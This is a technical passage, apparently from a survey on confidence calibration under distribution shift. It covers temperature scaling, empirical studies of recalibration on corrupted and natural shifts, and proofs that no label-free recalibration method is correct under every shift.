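Suppose half the target inputs in the two-class example come from the source distribution and the other half have added noise. At x = 2, the answer is right for 98% of clean inputs but only 73% of noisy ones. Both kinds have the same raw logit of 8 and are about equally common there, so their combined accuracy is 86%. A map that returns 0.86 is correct for the pool, but it is about 12 points too low for the clean inputs and 13 too high for the noisy ones. This difference is grouping loss, which no function of the score can remove.

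A single temperature does not calibrate even the pooled data. The temperature needed to match the combined accuracy rises from 3.0 at x = 0.5 to 4.4 at x = 2 and 7.7 at x = 4, because noisy inputs make up more of the extreme values. An isotonic map fitted on labels from the mixture could calibrate the pooled data by following this curve. Calibrating clean and noisy inputs separately would require a correction that depends on which kind each input is.

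Yu and colleagues built such a correction. They fitted a separate temperature on labelled data from each of several domains, then trained a linear regression to predict these temperatures from the network's internal features. The regression gives each new input its own temperature. They tested the method on microscope images of cells, using labelled images from four experiments for fitting and 14 unseen experiments for testing. With a ResNet-50, a single pooled temperature gave an average ECE of 13.8% on the unseen experiments, and the predicted temperatures gave 5.3%. The improvement was smaller on unseen ImageNet-C domains, from 5.7% to 4.6%. Replacing the linear regression with more flexible methods hardly changed the results on the cell images. The gain seems to come from having labels in several domains, which lets the regression learn how the right temperature varies between them.

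Without such labels, finding a signal that distinguishes the inputs is hard. Bahi strongly perturbed the features of a random half of the nodes in a simulated graph, then varied the temperature from node to node without using target labels. This improved the separation of right from wrong answers only marginally, and a version that ignored the graph structure did about as well. Bahi presents this as a test of the claim that a single temperature is optimal, but that claim covers only uniform shifts. Here only half the nodes were perturbed, so per-node temperatures could in principle have helped. The experiment shows only that the signals it used were too weak.

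### Swapping high and low accuracy

In *Re-Examining Calibration*, Si, Min and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when accuracy changes drastically between fitting and use. Their system answers open-ended questions by retrieving passages from Wikipedia and extracting a short answer. They resampled its answers to create one set with 90% right answers and another with 10%, then fitted T on each set and tested it on the other. They chose the T that minimized ECE instead of log loss, because a question can have several right candidate answers or none. The last column comes from a companion experiment at the same accuracies.

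| Accuracy where fitted | Fitted T | ECE where fitted | Accuracy where tested | ECE where tested | ECE without scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.47 | 7.2% | 10% | 80.5% | 70.0% |
| 10% | 10.00 | 12.2% | 90% | 63.9% | 8.0% |

In both directions, the transferred temperature was worse than no correction. The published errors imply a mean confidence of about 90% on the set where 10% of answers were right, and about 26% on the set where 90% were right. The second case is severe underconfidence, even though the correction suited the data it was fitted on.

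Si and colleagues created these sets by selecting on correctness, which is an unusual kind of shift. The score distributions within the right answers and within the wrong answers stay the same, and only the proportions of right and wrong answers change. It works like label shift with "right" and "wrong" as the two classes. Going from 90% to 10% accuracy divides the odds of a right answer by 81 at every score. If answers with a given score were right 99% of the time before the shift, they are right 55% of the time after it.

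On the log-odds scale, this subtracts 4.4 from every score. Temperature scaling can only divide scores, so it cannot make this adjustment exactly, even when fitted with target labels. In the Gaussian example, division was enough to correct each shift. The kind of shift therefore determines both the right temperature and whether a temperature is the right form of correction.

The swap is a stress test, and its error sizes are not typical of a change of dataset. In the same paper, Si and colleagues fitted a temperature on Google search questions and applied it to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining two passages. Accuracy fell from 33% to 25%, and the ECE after scaling rose from 4.0% to 12.5%. Without scaling, the ECE on HotpotQA was 41.0%, so the temperature worked less well on the new dataset but was still far better than no scaling.

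### Why more flexible maps do not escape

In the two-class example, a more flexible map would do no better than temperature scaling, which has only one parameter but already fits the source perfectly. Given enough source data, isotonic regression and a spline map, which uses a smooth curve instead of steps, would both converge to the same curve and be overconfident by the same 19 points under added noise. More flexibility brings a map closer to the source curve, but the error comes from the difference between the source and target curves.

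A per-input temperature fitted on source data has the same weakness. In the example, the best temperature for every source input is 2, so a model that predicts temperatures from x would learn to return 2 everywhere. Bahi makes this argument about graph calibrators that learn a temperature for each node. They fit a slope of 1 on the source, and more labelled source data cannot help them learn the different slope on the target.

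A per-input map has a slightly better chance on real data, because a source dataset contains both easy and hard inputs, and the map might treat shifted inputs like the hard ones. Joy, Pinto and colleagues (2022) tried this with image classifiers in *Sample-dependent Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Improved Calibration*. A small network models how the features of each class cluster. Images that contribute most to the calibration error tend to lie far from the centre of their cluster, so a second small network predicts the temperature from the image's position relative to the clusters. They trained both networks on held-out labelled source images. The table gives the ECE on clean and corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

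| Network and test images | No scaling | One temperature | Temperature per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet, clean | 2.15% | 0.93% | 0.76% |
| WideResNet, corrupted | 15.70% | 12.19% | 12.03% |
| ResNet-50, clean | 3.75% | 1.41% | 1.13% |
| ResNet-50, corrupted | 18.48% | 12.72% | 10.86% |

Per-image temperatures had the lowest average error in every row, but most of the error on corrupted images remained. Compared with a single temperature, they reduced error by 0.16 points for the WideResNet, much less than the variation between training runs, and by 1.9 points for ResNet-50, about the same as the variation between runs. A map fitted on clean images can learn to lower confidence on unusual inputs, but not how much to lower it for a particular corruption.

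Roschewitz and colleagues found no advantage for flexibility on natural shifts either. They compared temperature scaling, isotonic regression, a combination of the two, and an energy-based method that computes a temperature for each input from its logits. Including photographs of unrelated textures in the fitting data made a significant difference, and once the researchers controlled for this, the four methods did not differ significantly. Temperature scaling with the texture images was at least as good as the energy-based method, which was designed specifically for shift. Another method, which adjusts each temperature by the input's distance from familiar examples, helped considerably on mammograms, made calibration worse for some combinations on tissue slides, and had little effect on several other tasks.

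The texture images improved calibration on the shifted data even though they did not resemble it, probably because the network cannot answer them correctly, which pushes the fitted map towards lower confidence. On several tasks, they also made calibration on the source worse. *Adaptive Calibrator Ensemble for Model Calibration under Distribution Shift* explains in the same way why maps fitted on artificially perturbed images do poorly on clean ones. In the two-class example, a temperature of 4 is exactly right for the weaker signal, but on the source it lowers mean confidence to 74% while accuracy is still 84%.

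## Source-fitted recalibration measured on shifted images

Ovadia and colleagues carried out the first large comparison of how well calibration methods work when images change. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, and fitted a temperature for each on clean validation images. They then tested the networks on 80 shifted versions of each test set, made by applying 16 types of corruption at five intensities each. They compared temperature scaling with the unscaled network and several other methods. The strongest of these was an ensemble, which averages the probabilities of ten networks trained from different random starting points.

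### A shrinking share of the error

Ovadia and colleagues published the quartiles of the ECE over all 80 versions and released the networks' predictions. *Improving model calibration with accuracy versus uncertainty optimization* (2020) used these predictions to calculate the ECE at the highest intensity alone, and the table gives the mean of those values over the 16 corruption types. The lower quartile is a rough stand-in for mild shift.

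| Dataset and shifted images | Unscaled | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, lower quartile | 5.7% | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| CIFAR-10, median | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 28.8% | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| CIFAR-10, mean at intensity 5 | 31.5% | 19.9% | 16.1% |
| ImageNet, lower quartile | 5.7% | 3.1% | 2.2% |
| ImageNet, median | 10.2% | 7.2% | 3.2% |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 16.4% | 12.9% | 5.3% |
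| ImageNet, mean at intensity 5 | 19.4% | 16.0% | 8.8% |

Temperature scaling did better than no recalibration in every row of the table, but it lost most of its relative benefit under shift. On clean images, Guo and colleagues found that it removed 82% of a ResNet's ECE on CIFAR-10 and 66% on ImageNet. At intensity 5, it removed only 37% and 18%. Guo and colleagues used deeper networks, so the comparison is approximate, but the table also shows a decline on ImageNet, from 46% at the lower quartile to 18% at intensity 5.

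The size of the correction did not shrink. On ImageNet, temperature scaling lowered the ECE by 2.6 points at the lower quartile and 3.4 points at intensity 5, while the ECE before scaling more than tripled. On CIFAR-10, the reduction grew from 3.5 to 11.6 points. This is probably because a temperature has less effect on confidences near 1 than on lower ones, which corrupted images tend to produce more often. In the two-class case, T = 1.6 lowers a confidence of 0.99 by only 4 points but a confidence of 0.80 by 10 points.

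Calibration error rose with every step in intensity. The unscaled CIFAR-10 network had a mean ECE of 4.6% on clean images, 9.8% at intensity 1 and 18.3% at intensity 3. For temperature scaling, the rank correlation between intensity and ECE was 1.0 on both datasets.

Calibration error also depended on the type of corruption. At intensity 5 on CIFAR-10, the ECE after temperature scaling was below 10.0% for a quarter of the corruption types and above 29.2% for another quarter. On ImageNet the figures were 9.6% and 23.6%. The temperature and the nominal intensity were the same in all these cases, so even a recalibration map fitted for that intensity could not have suited every type.

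At intensity 5, the unscaled network had an average log loss of 2.65. Assigning 10% to each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes would give 2.30, so the network's probabilities were worse than a uniform guess, even though many of its answers were still right. Scaling with the source-fitted temperature lowered the log loss to 1.85, so it was better than no scaling, although a large error remained.

Ensembles did better than temperature scaling in every row except the lower quartile on CIFAR-10. Averaging lowers confidence on inputs where the networks disagree, so the size of the correction can vary from image to image. A source-fitted temperature doesn't use this disagreement. Ovadia and colleagues checked whether the ensemble's advantage came simply from its size, but single networks with twice as many filters were no better calibrated under medium or strong shift. An ensemble of five networks was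 enough to get most of the gain. Even so, the ensembles' ECE exceeded 25% on a quarter of the CIFAR-10 corruption types at intensity 5.

Temperature scaling made calibration worse under shift when Ovadia and colleagues tested it on a network that predicts clicks on online advertisements. They trained the network on a dataset published by the company Criteo and simulated shift by replacing some of the categorical features with random values. Over the shifted versions, the median ECE was 9.7% without scaling and 11.3% with it, and the Brier score was worse too. These data aren't images, but the result shows that a source-fitted temperature can worsen calibration as well as improve it too little. Tomani and colleagues later found that temperature scaling also worsened calibration under shift for two image classifiers, EfficientNet-B7 and MobileNetV2.

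### Networks that start out underconfident

Temperature scaling helped the ResNets because they were already overconfident on clean images. A temperature above 1 lowered their confidence, and their confidence needed to be lower still on corrupted images. Later networks don't all start out overconfident. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues reported that the newest image classifiers at the time were among the best calibrated. This suggested that improving accuracy might solve the calibration problem on its own.

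Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, found a different pattern in three networks published in 2022 and 2023: ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA. They compared these with three older designs, a ResNet-50, a Vision Transformer (ViT) and a Swin Transformer, on ImageNet and 97 shifted versions of it:

- 95 sets of corrupted images, covering 19 types of corruption at five severities.
- ImageNet-V2, which contains 10,000 new photographs collected with the original ImageNet procedure.
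- ImageNet-A, which contains 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them.

For each network, they fitted four recalibration maps on a random tenth of the ordinary validation images: temperature scaling, an extension that mixes the temperature-scaled probabilities with the raw and uniform ones, isotonic regression, and a spline. They excluded corrupted copies of the fitting images from the tests.

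On ordinary ImageNet images, the newer networks were more accurate than the older ones but worse calibrated. ConvNeXt had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 9.4%, compared with 81.8% and 3.8% for the ViT. The newer networks were underconfident, so their fitted maps had to raise confidence. On the source images, temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6% and the ViT's to 2.1%.

Without recalibration, corruption made the older networks' calibration worse, as in the earlier studies. The newer networks' ECE fell as severity increased, even though their accuracy also fell. ImageNet-V2 showed the same contrast: the newer networks' ECE was 2.2 to 3.7 points lower than on the source, while the older networks' ECE was 1.6 to 5.1 points higher.

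Recalibration helped the newer networks at severities 1 and 2, but the benefit disappeared as the corruption got stronger. For EVA, temperature scaling raised the ECE by 1.8 points at severity 4 and by 3.4 points at severity 5. The other three maps also left EVA worse calibrated at these severities than no recalibration at all. On the natural shifts the results varied by network:

| Network | ImageNet-V2 | ImageNet-A |
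|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | Large improvement | Worse than no recalibration |
| EVA | Worse than no recalibration | Worse than no recalibration |
| ResNet-50 and ViT | Improvement | Smaller improvement |
| Swin Transformer | Little effect | Little effect |

Isotonic regression and the spline, the more flexible maps, beat temperature scaling on ordinary images for every network, but their advantage also shrank as severity increased. For the ViT at severity 5, temperature scaling did better.

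### Why the correction reverses

A recalibration map fitted to an underconfident network raises its confidence. Shift then usually lowers accuracy more than it lowers confidence. The network's original underconfidence would have offset some or all of this difference, but the map has removed that underconfidence, so the full difference appears as overconfidence.

Some simple arithmetic shows when this makes recalibration harmful. Suppose that accuracy exceeds mean confidence by u points on the source, and that a good map raises mean confidence by u. On the target, let accuracy fall by s points more than the network's raw confidence does. If the map still raises confidence by about u, and the errors within each distribution all have the same direction, then

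error without recalibration = |u − s|

error with recalibration = s

Recalibration reduces the error if s is less than half of u and increases it if s is larger. The increase grows until s equals u, where it reaches its maximum of u. An overconfident network has no such turning point. If its confidence exceeds its accuracy by o points on the source, its error on the target is o + s without recalibration and s with it, so recalibration removes o points but leaves the s points that the shift added. This is close to what Ovadia and colleagues measured on ImageNet, where temperature scaling removed about three points at every level of shift while the total error grew.

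The temperatures in the two-class example with normally distributed inputs show the same reversal. If the network's raw logit is x instead of 4x, the network is underconfident on the source, where the true log-odds are 2x, and the right source temperature is 0.5. With m = 1, the right temperature at noise variance v is v/2.

| Noise variance v | Right T | Accuracy | Mean confidence, unscaled | Mean confidence at source T = 0.5 |
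|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (source) | 0.5 | 84% | 74% | 84% |
| 2 | 1 | 76% | 76% | 86% |
| 4 | 2 | 69% | 80% | 88% |

At variance 2 the unscaled network is perfectly calibrated, and the source-fitted temperature makes it overconfident by 10 points. At variance 4 the network needs a temperature of 2, which lowers confidence, but the source-fitted temperature raises it. A source-fitted correction can therefore move confidence in the wrong direction, which adds to the error. A correction that is only the wrong size may still be better than none, as it was for the ResNets.

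ConvNeXt's u is about 9.4 points. The newer networks' raw errors fell by 2.2 to 3.7 points on ImageNet-V2, so s is in the same range, well under half of u. By this arithmetic, recalibration should help ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2, and it did. EVA's losses at severities 4 and 5 also fit the arithmetic, since s should grow with severity.

The formula fits ImageNet-A less well. ConvNeXt's raw error there was only slightly lower than on the source, and the network still looked underconfident on average. The formula therefore gives a small s, which means recalibration should have reduced the error, but it increased it. Two of the simplifying assumptions may be responsible. A temperature below 1 raises middling confidences more than high ones, so the map probably raised confidence by more than u on difficult photographs. The network may also have been overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident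 at others, which the calculation ignores.

### What the underconfidence does not protect against

The ECE of the unscaled newer networks falls partly because their underconfidence offsets the overconfidence caused by shift, so the fall alone doesn't show that they are more robust. An underconfident network is well calibrated only near the severity at which s equals u. Its confidence is too low on milder shifts and too high on stronger ones.

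Hekler and colleagues also found that the gap between confidence and accuracy changed less under shift for the newer networks than for the older ones. Under severe shift, the newer networks had a lower ECE even after recalibration. EVA was thus still better calibrated than an older network, even though temperature scaling raised EVA's ECE and lowered the older network's. This final ECE matters for choosing between networks, but the decision to recalibrate a given network depends on how recalibration changes its ECE.

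The cause of the underconfidence is unclear. Hekler and colleagues tested one trained version of each design, and these differed in architecture, pretraining data and regularisation at once. They suspect the training more than the architecture because of an experiment on photographs of skin lesions. They fine-tuned ConvNeXt, BEiT, the ViT and a ResNet on about 10,000 such images in seven classes, then applied 15 types of corruption, including some specific to dermatology, such as black corners. Calibration error rose with classification error for all four networks, including ConvNeXt and BEiT, which had previously become better calibrated as the images got worse.

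A network's name or year is therefore a poor predictor of how recalibration will behave under shift. The same design can be underconfident after one training procedure and not after another. Some procedures deliberately lower confidence. Label smoothing, for example, trains the network to give the labelled class a probability slightly below 1. Roschewitz and colleagues mention evidence that adding recalibration to such procedures can make calibration worse.

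### Measurements from 2026

Source-fitted recalibration still degrades under shift in experiments on newer methods and encoders. *Quantile Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration* (2026) tested source-fitted maps on corrupted CIFAR-100 images. Temperature scaling, isotonic regression and an adaptive form of temperature scaling improved on the unscaled network in many cases, but did much worse under severe corruption, especially noise. The paper's own method had the lowest average ECE at every severity among methods that used no additional unfamiliar images, but its ECE also rose steadily with severity.

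Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested 16 encoders on satellite and aerial images. An encoder is a network that turns an image into a list of features, and the researchers trained a linear classifier on the features from each one. Eight encoders were pretrained on satellite or aerial images and seven on ordinary photographs, including a version of DINOv3, a recent family trained without labels. The last was a simple baseline with random filters. The researchers fitted a temperature for each classifier on 400 clean images and kept it fixed. They then added simulated clouds, sensor noise or motion blur at five severities.

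The encoders were well calibrated on clean images, with an average ECE of 3 to 4%. The table gives their mean accuracy over four datasets.

| Images | Severity 3 | Severity 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Clouds | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 66% | 47% |

Mean accuracy was 84% on clean images. Under cloud, accuracy fell much more than confidence, and almost every encoder became overconfident. At the highest cloud severity, ECE without temperature scaling ranged from 32% to 82%. Neither the source-fitted temperatures nor ensembles of five linear classifiers could counteract this loss of calibration.

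At severity 5, the highest level, clouds cover the whole image, and no calibration method can recover information that the image no longer contains. A calibrated classifier could still assign very low confidence to its predictions, but the encoders did not. As a result, the common safeguard of abstaining when confidence is low also failed. Coverage, the share of images still classified under such a rule, stayed close to 100% at this severity, though only 15% of the predictions were correct.

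Lehmann and colleagues also tested whether calibration on clean images predicts which encoder will be best calibrated under shift. They ranked the 16 encoders by ECE on clean images and again at cloud severity 3. Kendall's τ between the two rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.07. A single value of τ is imprecise with only 16 encoders, but the agreement fell as severity increased under all three types of corruption. Low ECE on the source data is therefore weak evidence even for choosing between models to use under shift.

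Lehmann and colleagues replaced the linear classifier with a Gaussian process, a probabilistic model that averages over many possible functions instead of fitting one. This less confident classifier roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

Artificial corruption may exaggerate what happens in ordinary use. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) tested a more natural shift by fitting temperatures on chest X-rays from CheXpert and applying them to another dataset, MIMIC-CXR. A ResNet and a DenseNet each had a separate temperature for two conditions, a collapsed lung and fluid around the lung. All four temperatures were between 0.75 and 0.82. Because these are below 1, both networks were underconfident on CheXpert. On MIMIC-CXR, the changes in ECE were mixed, but confidence on wrong answers rose in every case.

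Any temperature below 1 raises confidence on wrong answers, including on the source data, so this rise alone isn't evidence that the transfer failed. With T = 0.75, for example, confidence in a wrong answer rises from 0.80 to about 0.86. The mixed changes in ECE are more informative because they show that a correction suited to one collection of X-rays did not reliably improve calibration on the other. The higher confidence on wrong answers still matters in practice if doctors review only cases below a fixed confidence threshold, because they then review fewer of the mistakes.

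A fitted temperature below 1 is a warning sign that can be detected without target data. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding such temperatures as a safeguard when validation sets are small, and doing so would also prevent this kind of reversal. But it would have left ConvNeXt with an ECE of 9.4% instead of 1.6% on ordinary images, and it would have lost the improvement on ImageNet-V2, where the correction worked well. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how far accuracy will fall relative to confidence on the target, which cannot be determined from the source data.

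## Why no label-free recalibration is correct under every shift

No label-free recalibration method can be correct under every shift, however much unlabelled data it has. These methods combine labelled source data with unlabelled target inputs, which are often plentiful. A hospital with a new scanner, for example, has thousands of new images long before doctors have labelled them. The target inputs might show how far accuracy will fall on the target, which the labelled source data don't. Label-free recalibration can therefore do more than a source-fitted map, for example by giving more weight to the kinds of input that have become more common.

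### Two targets with the same unlabelled data

Afrin and Shihab prove this by constructing two targets that differ only in their labels:

1. On both targets, every input is the same and the network gives it the same score.
2. On target A the network's answer is right with probability 1/4. On target B it is right with probability 3/4.
3. A label-free method receives labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. Both are the same for A and B, so the method returns the same corrected score q.
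4. Its calibration error is |q − 1/4| on A and |q − 3/4| on B. These errors add up to at least 1/2, so at least one of them is 1/4 or more.

The proof holds however the method computes q. More unlabelled data would only add copies of the same input. Randomizing the method doesn't help either, because q would have the same distribution on both targets, so its expected errors would still add up to at least 1/2.

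If the network is right on this input three times out of four in the source data, target B involves no shift. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives a more extreme example, in which the photographs stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped. No test on the photographs alone could detect the swap.

### How large the unavoidable error is

More generally, if the accuracies on the two targets are a and b, the error on at least one target is at least |a − b|/2. A method that returns the midpoint of a and b has exactly this error on both.

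The same limit applies when the targets contain many different inputs. By the earlier lower bound, the calibration error is at least |π − μ|, the gap between accuracy and mean confidence. A label-free method has the same μ on both targets, so

max(CE_A, CE_B) ≥ max(|π_A − μ|, |π_B − μ|) ≥ ½ · |π_A − π_B|

If nothing restricts the shift, the network's answers could be always wrong or always right, so no corrected score can guarantee an error below 0.5. A score of 0.5 is the safest because it is never off by more than 0.5, whereas a score of 0.9 is off by 0.9 if the answers are always wrong.

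A constant score of 0.5 cannot separate right answers from wrong ones, and it is 0.4 too low if the network is right 90% of the time. Protecting against every conceivable shift therefore means discarding all the information in the original confidence.

The same happens with prediction sets, which list several possible labels instead of giving one answer with a probability. A set is usually required to contain the true label with a chosen probability, such as 90%. *Conformal Calibration Transfer* (Doula, 2026) proves that if a label-free method must meet this requirement under every shift, its sets contain on average at least 90% of all classes in the worst case. With 1,000 classes, that is at least 900 labels per input on average. If a target's labels are completely random, a set contains the true label 90% of the time only if it lists 90% of the classes on average. Without labels, the method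 cannot distinguish this target from one on which the network is accurate, so it must return equally large sets for both.

### One change in the inputs, three explanations

Random labels and swapped names are unlikely in practice, but everyday causes can create the same ambiguity. Suppose half the patients at a clinic have flu, and 80% of patients with flu cough, as do 20% of the others. A network answers "flu" if a patient coughs and "no flu" otherwise. Half the patients in this source distribution cough, and both answers are right 80% of the time. The network's confidence is always 0.80, which for every patient is the true probability that its answer is right.

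Later, 68% of patients cough. There are at least three possible reasons:

- A new referral rule sends more coughing patients to the clinic, but a coughing patient is as likely to have flu as before. This is covariate shift.
- A flu outbreak raises the share of patients with flu, but flu causes coughing as often as before. This is label shift.
- A cold makes more of the patients without flu cough, while the share with flu stays the same. This is conditional shift.

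| Explanation | Patients with flu | Right confidence for "flu" | Right confidence for "no flu" | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Referral rule | 61% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 80% |
| Flu outbreak | 80% | 0.94 | 0.50 | 80% |
| Cold | 50% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 62% |

For 68% of patients to cough during the outbreak, 80 of every 100 must have flu. Of those 80, 64 cough, as do 4 of the other 20. A prediction of "flu" is therefore right for 64 of the 68 coughing patients, or 94%. Of the 32 patients who don't cough, 16 have flu, so a prediction of "no flu" is right for only half of them.

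The unlabelled data are the same in all three cases, so a label-free method must return the same pair of confidences each time. If it leaves both at 0.80, it is correct for the referral rule, but its confidence in "no flu" is 0.30 too high under the outbreak. If it corrects for an outbreak, its confidence in "no flu" is 0.30 too low under the referral rule. The midpoints, 0.87 and 0.65, would be wrong under both the outbreak and the referral rule.

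As in the earlier label-shift example, an ECE based on confidence alone would miss the errors under the outbreak, because they cancel and accuracy stays at 80%. The cold does affect the ECE. Accuracy under the cold is 18 points lower than under the referral rule, so every label-free method has a calibration error of at least 0.09 under at least one of the two.

### When unlabelled data determine accuracy

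The flu example is a case of a more general result, proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022). The paper assumes perfect knowledge of the labelled source distribution and the distribution of unlabelled target inputs, so the result doesn't depend on sample size. One can then determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target if and only if this knowledge and the assumptions about the shift leave just one possibility for the target label probabilities, p(y|x).

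One direction is easy. If p(y|x) is known for every target input, averaging the probability of the classifier's answers gives its accuracy.

For the other direction, suppose two different versions of p(y|x) both fit the data and the assumptions. With two classes, 0 and 1, choose a classifier that predicts 0 wherever the first version gives class 1 a higher probability than the second, and 1 wherever it gives class 1 a lower one. This classifier is less accurate under the first version than under the second, so the data do not determine its accuracy.

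The result is about arbitrary classifiers, so a particular classifier can be an exception. The clinic's network is 80% accurate under both the referral rule and the outbreak, although p(y|x) differs between them. A classifier that answers "flu" for everyone is 61% accurate under the referral rule and 80% accurate under the outbreak. Garg and colleagues give a similar example with two overlapping normal distributions. They overstate the result when they say that covariate shift and label shift lead to different errors for every classifier, because a sign error in their derivation hides the cases in which the two errors are equal.

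Recalibration needs only the average accuracy at each score, not the full p(y|x). But that average also depends on the target labels, so estimating it without them requires an assumption about how the target relates to the source. Garg and colleagues conclude that every method of estimating target accuracy relies on such an assumption, stated or not, including their own, average thresholded confidence.

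### The origin of the argument

Using two indistinguishable targets goes back at least to *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010). Domain adaptation means learning a classifier for a target from labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs. Label-free recalibration is a different task, but the same information is available.

In one construction, the inputs are points on a line. The source contains only the odd-numbered points, all labeled 0, and the target contains only the even-numbered points, labeled either all 0 or all 1. Any classifier's error rates on the two possible targets add up to 1, so it is wrong at least half the time on one of them. A classifier that gives the same answer everywhere is always right on one target and always wrong on the other, which is the extreme case of the calibration argument.

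Both targets satisfy the covariate-shift assumption because no point occurs in both source and target, so no point's label probabilities have changed. This holds however close together the source and target inputs are. The covariate-shift assumption therefore determines the target labels only if the target inputs also occur in the source, or if a further assumption, such as smoothness, links neighbouring points.

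Ben-David and colleagues also show that reweighting, a common correction for covariate shift, can help greatly or do great harm on the same unlabelled data. Suppose the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Inputs between 0.7 and 0.9 have label 0, and all others have label 1. The learner can only choose a cutoff, predicting 1 below it and 0 above it. The best cutoff for the source is 0.7, which is wrong only for inputs above 0.9.

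Now suppose the target contains only inputs above 0.9. Reweighting gives the most weight to source examples in that range, which moves the cutoff to 1, so the classifier predicts 1 throughout the target. This raises accuracy from 0% to 100% if the labels there are still 1, but lowers it from 100% to 0% if they have changed to 0.

### What the argument leaves open

The proof shows that every label-free method fails on some shift, but not that these methods fail on the shifts common in practice. In the clinic example, leaving the confidence at 0.80 is exactly right under the referral rule, and correcting for label shift is exactly right under the outbreak. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) reports a simulation of label shift in which estimating the new class frequencies without target labels worked almost as well as knowing them, and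 both gave near-perfect calibration.

Unlabelled data can also show that the inputs have changed. A rise in coughing from 50% to 68% would be unmistakable in a sample of 1,000 patients. Such data can rule out some explanations. If 90% of patients coughed, label shift alone could not be responsible, because only 80% of patients with flu cough. But unlabelled data can't confirm an explanation if another one predicts the same distribution of inputs.

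Afrin and Shihab tested this by simulating known kinds of shift, starting from real records of language models grading answers. They fitted a Platt map on the source and compared it with two corrections, one estimated without target labels and one of the same kind that used the true ratios between target and source. The table gives the mean Brier score on the target, where lower is better.

| Simulated shift | Source-fitted map | Label-free correction | Correction with true ratios |
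|---|---|---|---|
| Strong covariate shift | 0.324 | 0.256 | 0.257 |
| Label shift | 0.233 | 0.214 | 0.173 |
| Conditional shift | 0.314 | 0.313 | 0.314 |

In the experiments on covariate and label shift, the correction designed for each kind of shift helped. The covariate shift was designed so that weighting would matter, and under a milder one weighting made almost no difference. The conditional shift kept the distribution of scores the same but reversed the probability of a right answer at each score. The true ratio of target to source score densities is then 1 everywhere, so weighting by it changes nothing. This is close to the situation in the proof, where the labels change and the unlabelled data do not.

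### Are such shifts realistic?

The proof needs only two plausible targets with the same unlabelled data, so the problem isn't limited to extreme shifts such as cats and dogs swapping names. A referral rule and a flu outbreak are both plausible, and the right confidence in "no flu" differs by 0.30 between them. An error of 1/2 is unrealistic, because it requires that accuracy could be anywhere between 0 and 1.

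Changes in p(y|x), the label probabilities given the input, also seem to be common. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) examined natural shifts in five tabular datasets using 86,000 model configurations. Shifts in p(y|x) were the most prevalent kind, although existing benchmarks implicitly focused on covariate shift. Five tabular datasets can't establish how common such shifts are in images or text, but they show that conditional shift occurs in real data.

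Even so, the size of the covariate shift, which researchers can usually measure, may give a rough idea of the size of the conditional shift, which they usually can't. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) compared the two using data from two projects that repeated the same experiments at many sites. By its measures, the covariate shift between sites was at least as large as the conditional shift most of the time, and the two tended to grow together. However, the covariate shift was sometimes smaller, and the data concern experimental effects, not classifiers.

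Even a rough limit of this kind would be useful, because a narrower range of plausible accuracies reduces the unavoidable error. If we had good reason to believe that accuracy on the target lies between 65% and 80%, a mean confidence of 72.5% would differ from it by at most 7.5 percentage points. Errors at individual scores could still be larger, because this limits only the average error.

### Which step fails with labels or an assumption

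Step 3 of the proof no longer holds if the method has target labels, because it no longer receives the same data on both targets. About a quarter of the labelled answers are right on target A, and about three quarters on target B. With 15 labels, choosing B if most of the answers are right and A otherwise picks the wrong target less than 2% of the time.

In practice, accuracy can take any value from 0 to 1, not just one of two, so estimating it requires more labels. According to *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026), the number of fresh labels that suffices to estimate a model's accuracy to within α, with failure probability δ, grows in proportion to log(1/δ)/α². Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound, gives about 740 labels for an error of at most 5 percentage points with 95% confidence.

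*The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (Han, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a similar number of labels is also necessary for the related problem of setting score thresholds for prediction sets that must be reliable for every class. Halving the tolerated error in the thresholds takes about four times as many labels. This holds even with unlimited unlabelled target inputs, so they cannot replace the labels.

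An assumption about the shift makes step 2 fail instead, by ruling out at least one of the two targets. Under covariate shift, if an input occurs in the source, an answer that was right with probability 3/4 there is still right with probability 3/4 on the target, so Target A is impossible. The unlabelled data fit both targets, so evidence for the assumption has to come from elsewhere. At the clinic, staff would know whether the referral rule had changed, and laboratory reports might show an outbreak.

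Han and colleagues stress that their impossibility result is compatible with guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or a limit on how much the distribution can change, since each assumption reduces the number of possible targets. Under such an assumption, unlabelled data can be very valuable. Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, describe settings in which most of the data a learner needs can be unlabelled target inputs. They also prove that, even under very strong assumptions, the total amount of data needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows.

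Even a correct assumption about the shift may leave several solutions possible. *Conformal Prediction under Exponential-Tilt Joint Shift* (2026) gives an example in which the inputs are independent of the label on the source. A change in the label frequencies then doesn't change the input distribution, so even unlimited unlabelled data cannot reveal the new frequencies. A method can add a penalty that favours one of the possible solutions, but the penalty doesn't provide information about which one is correct.

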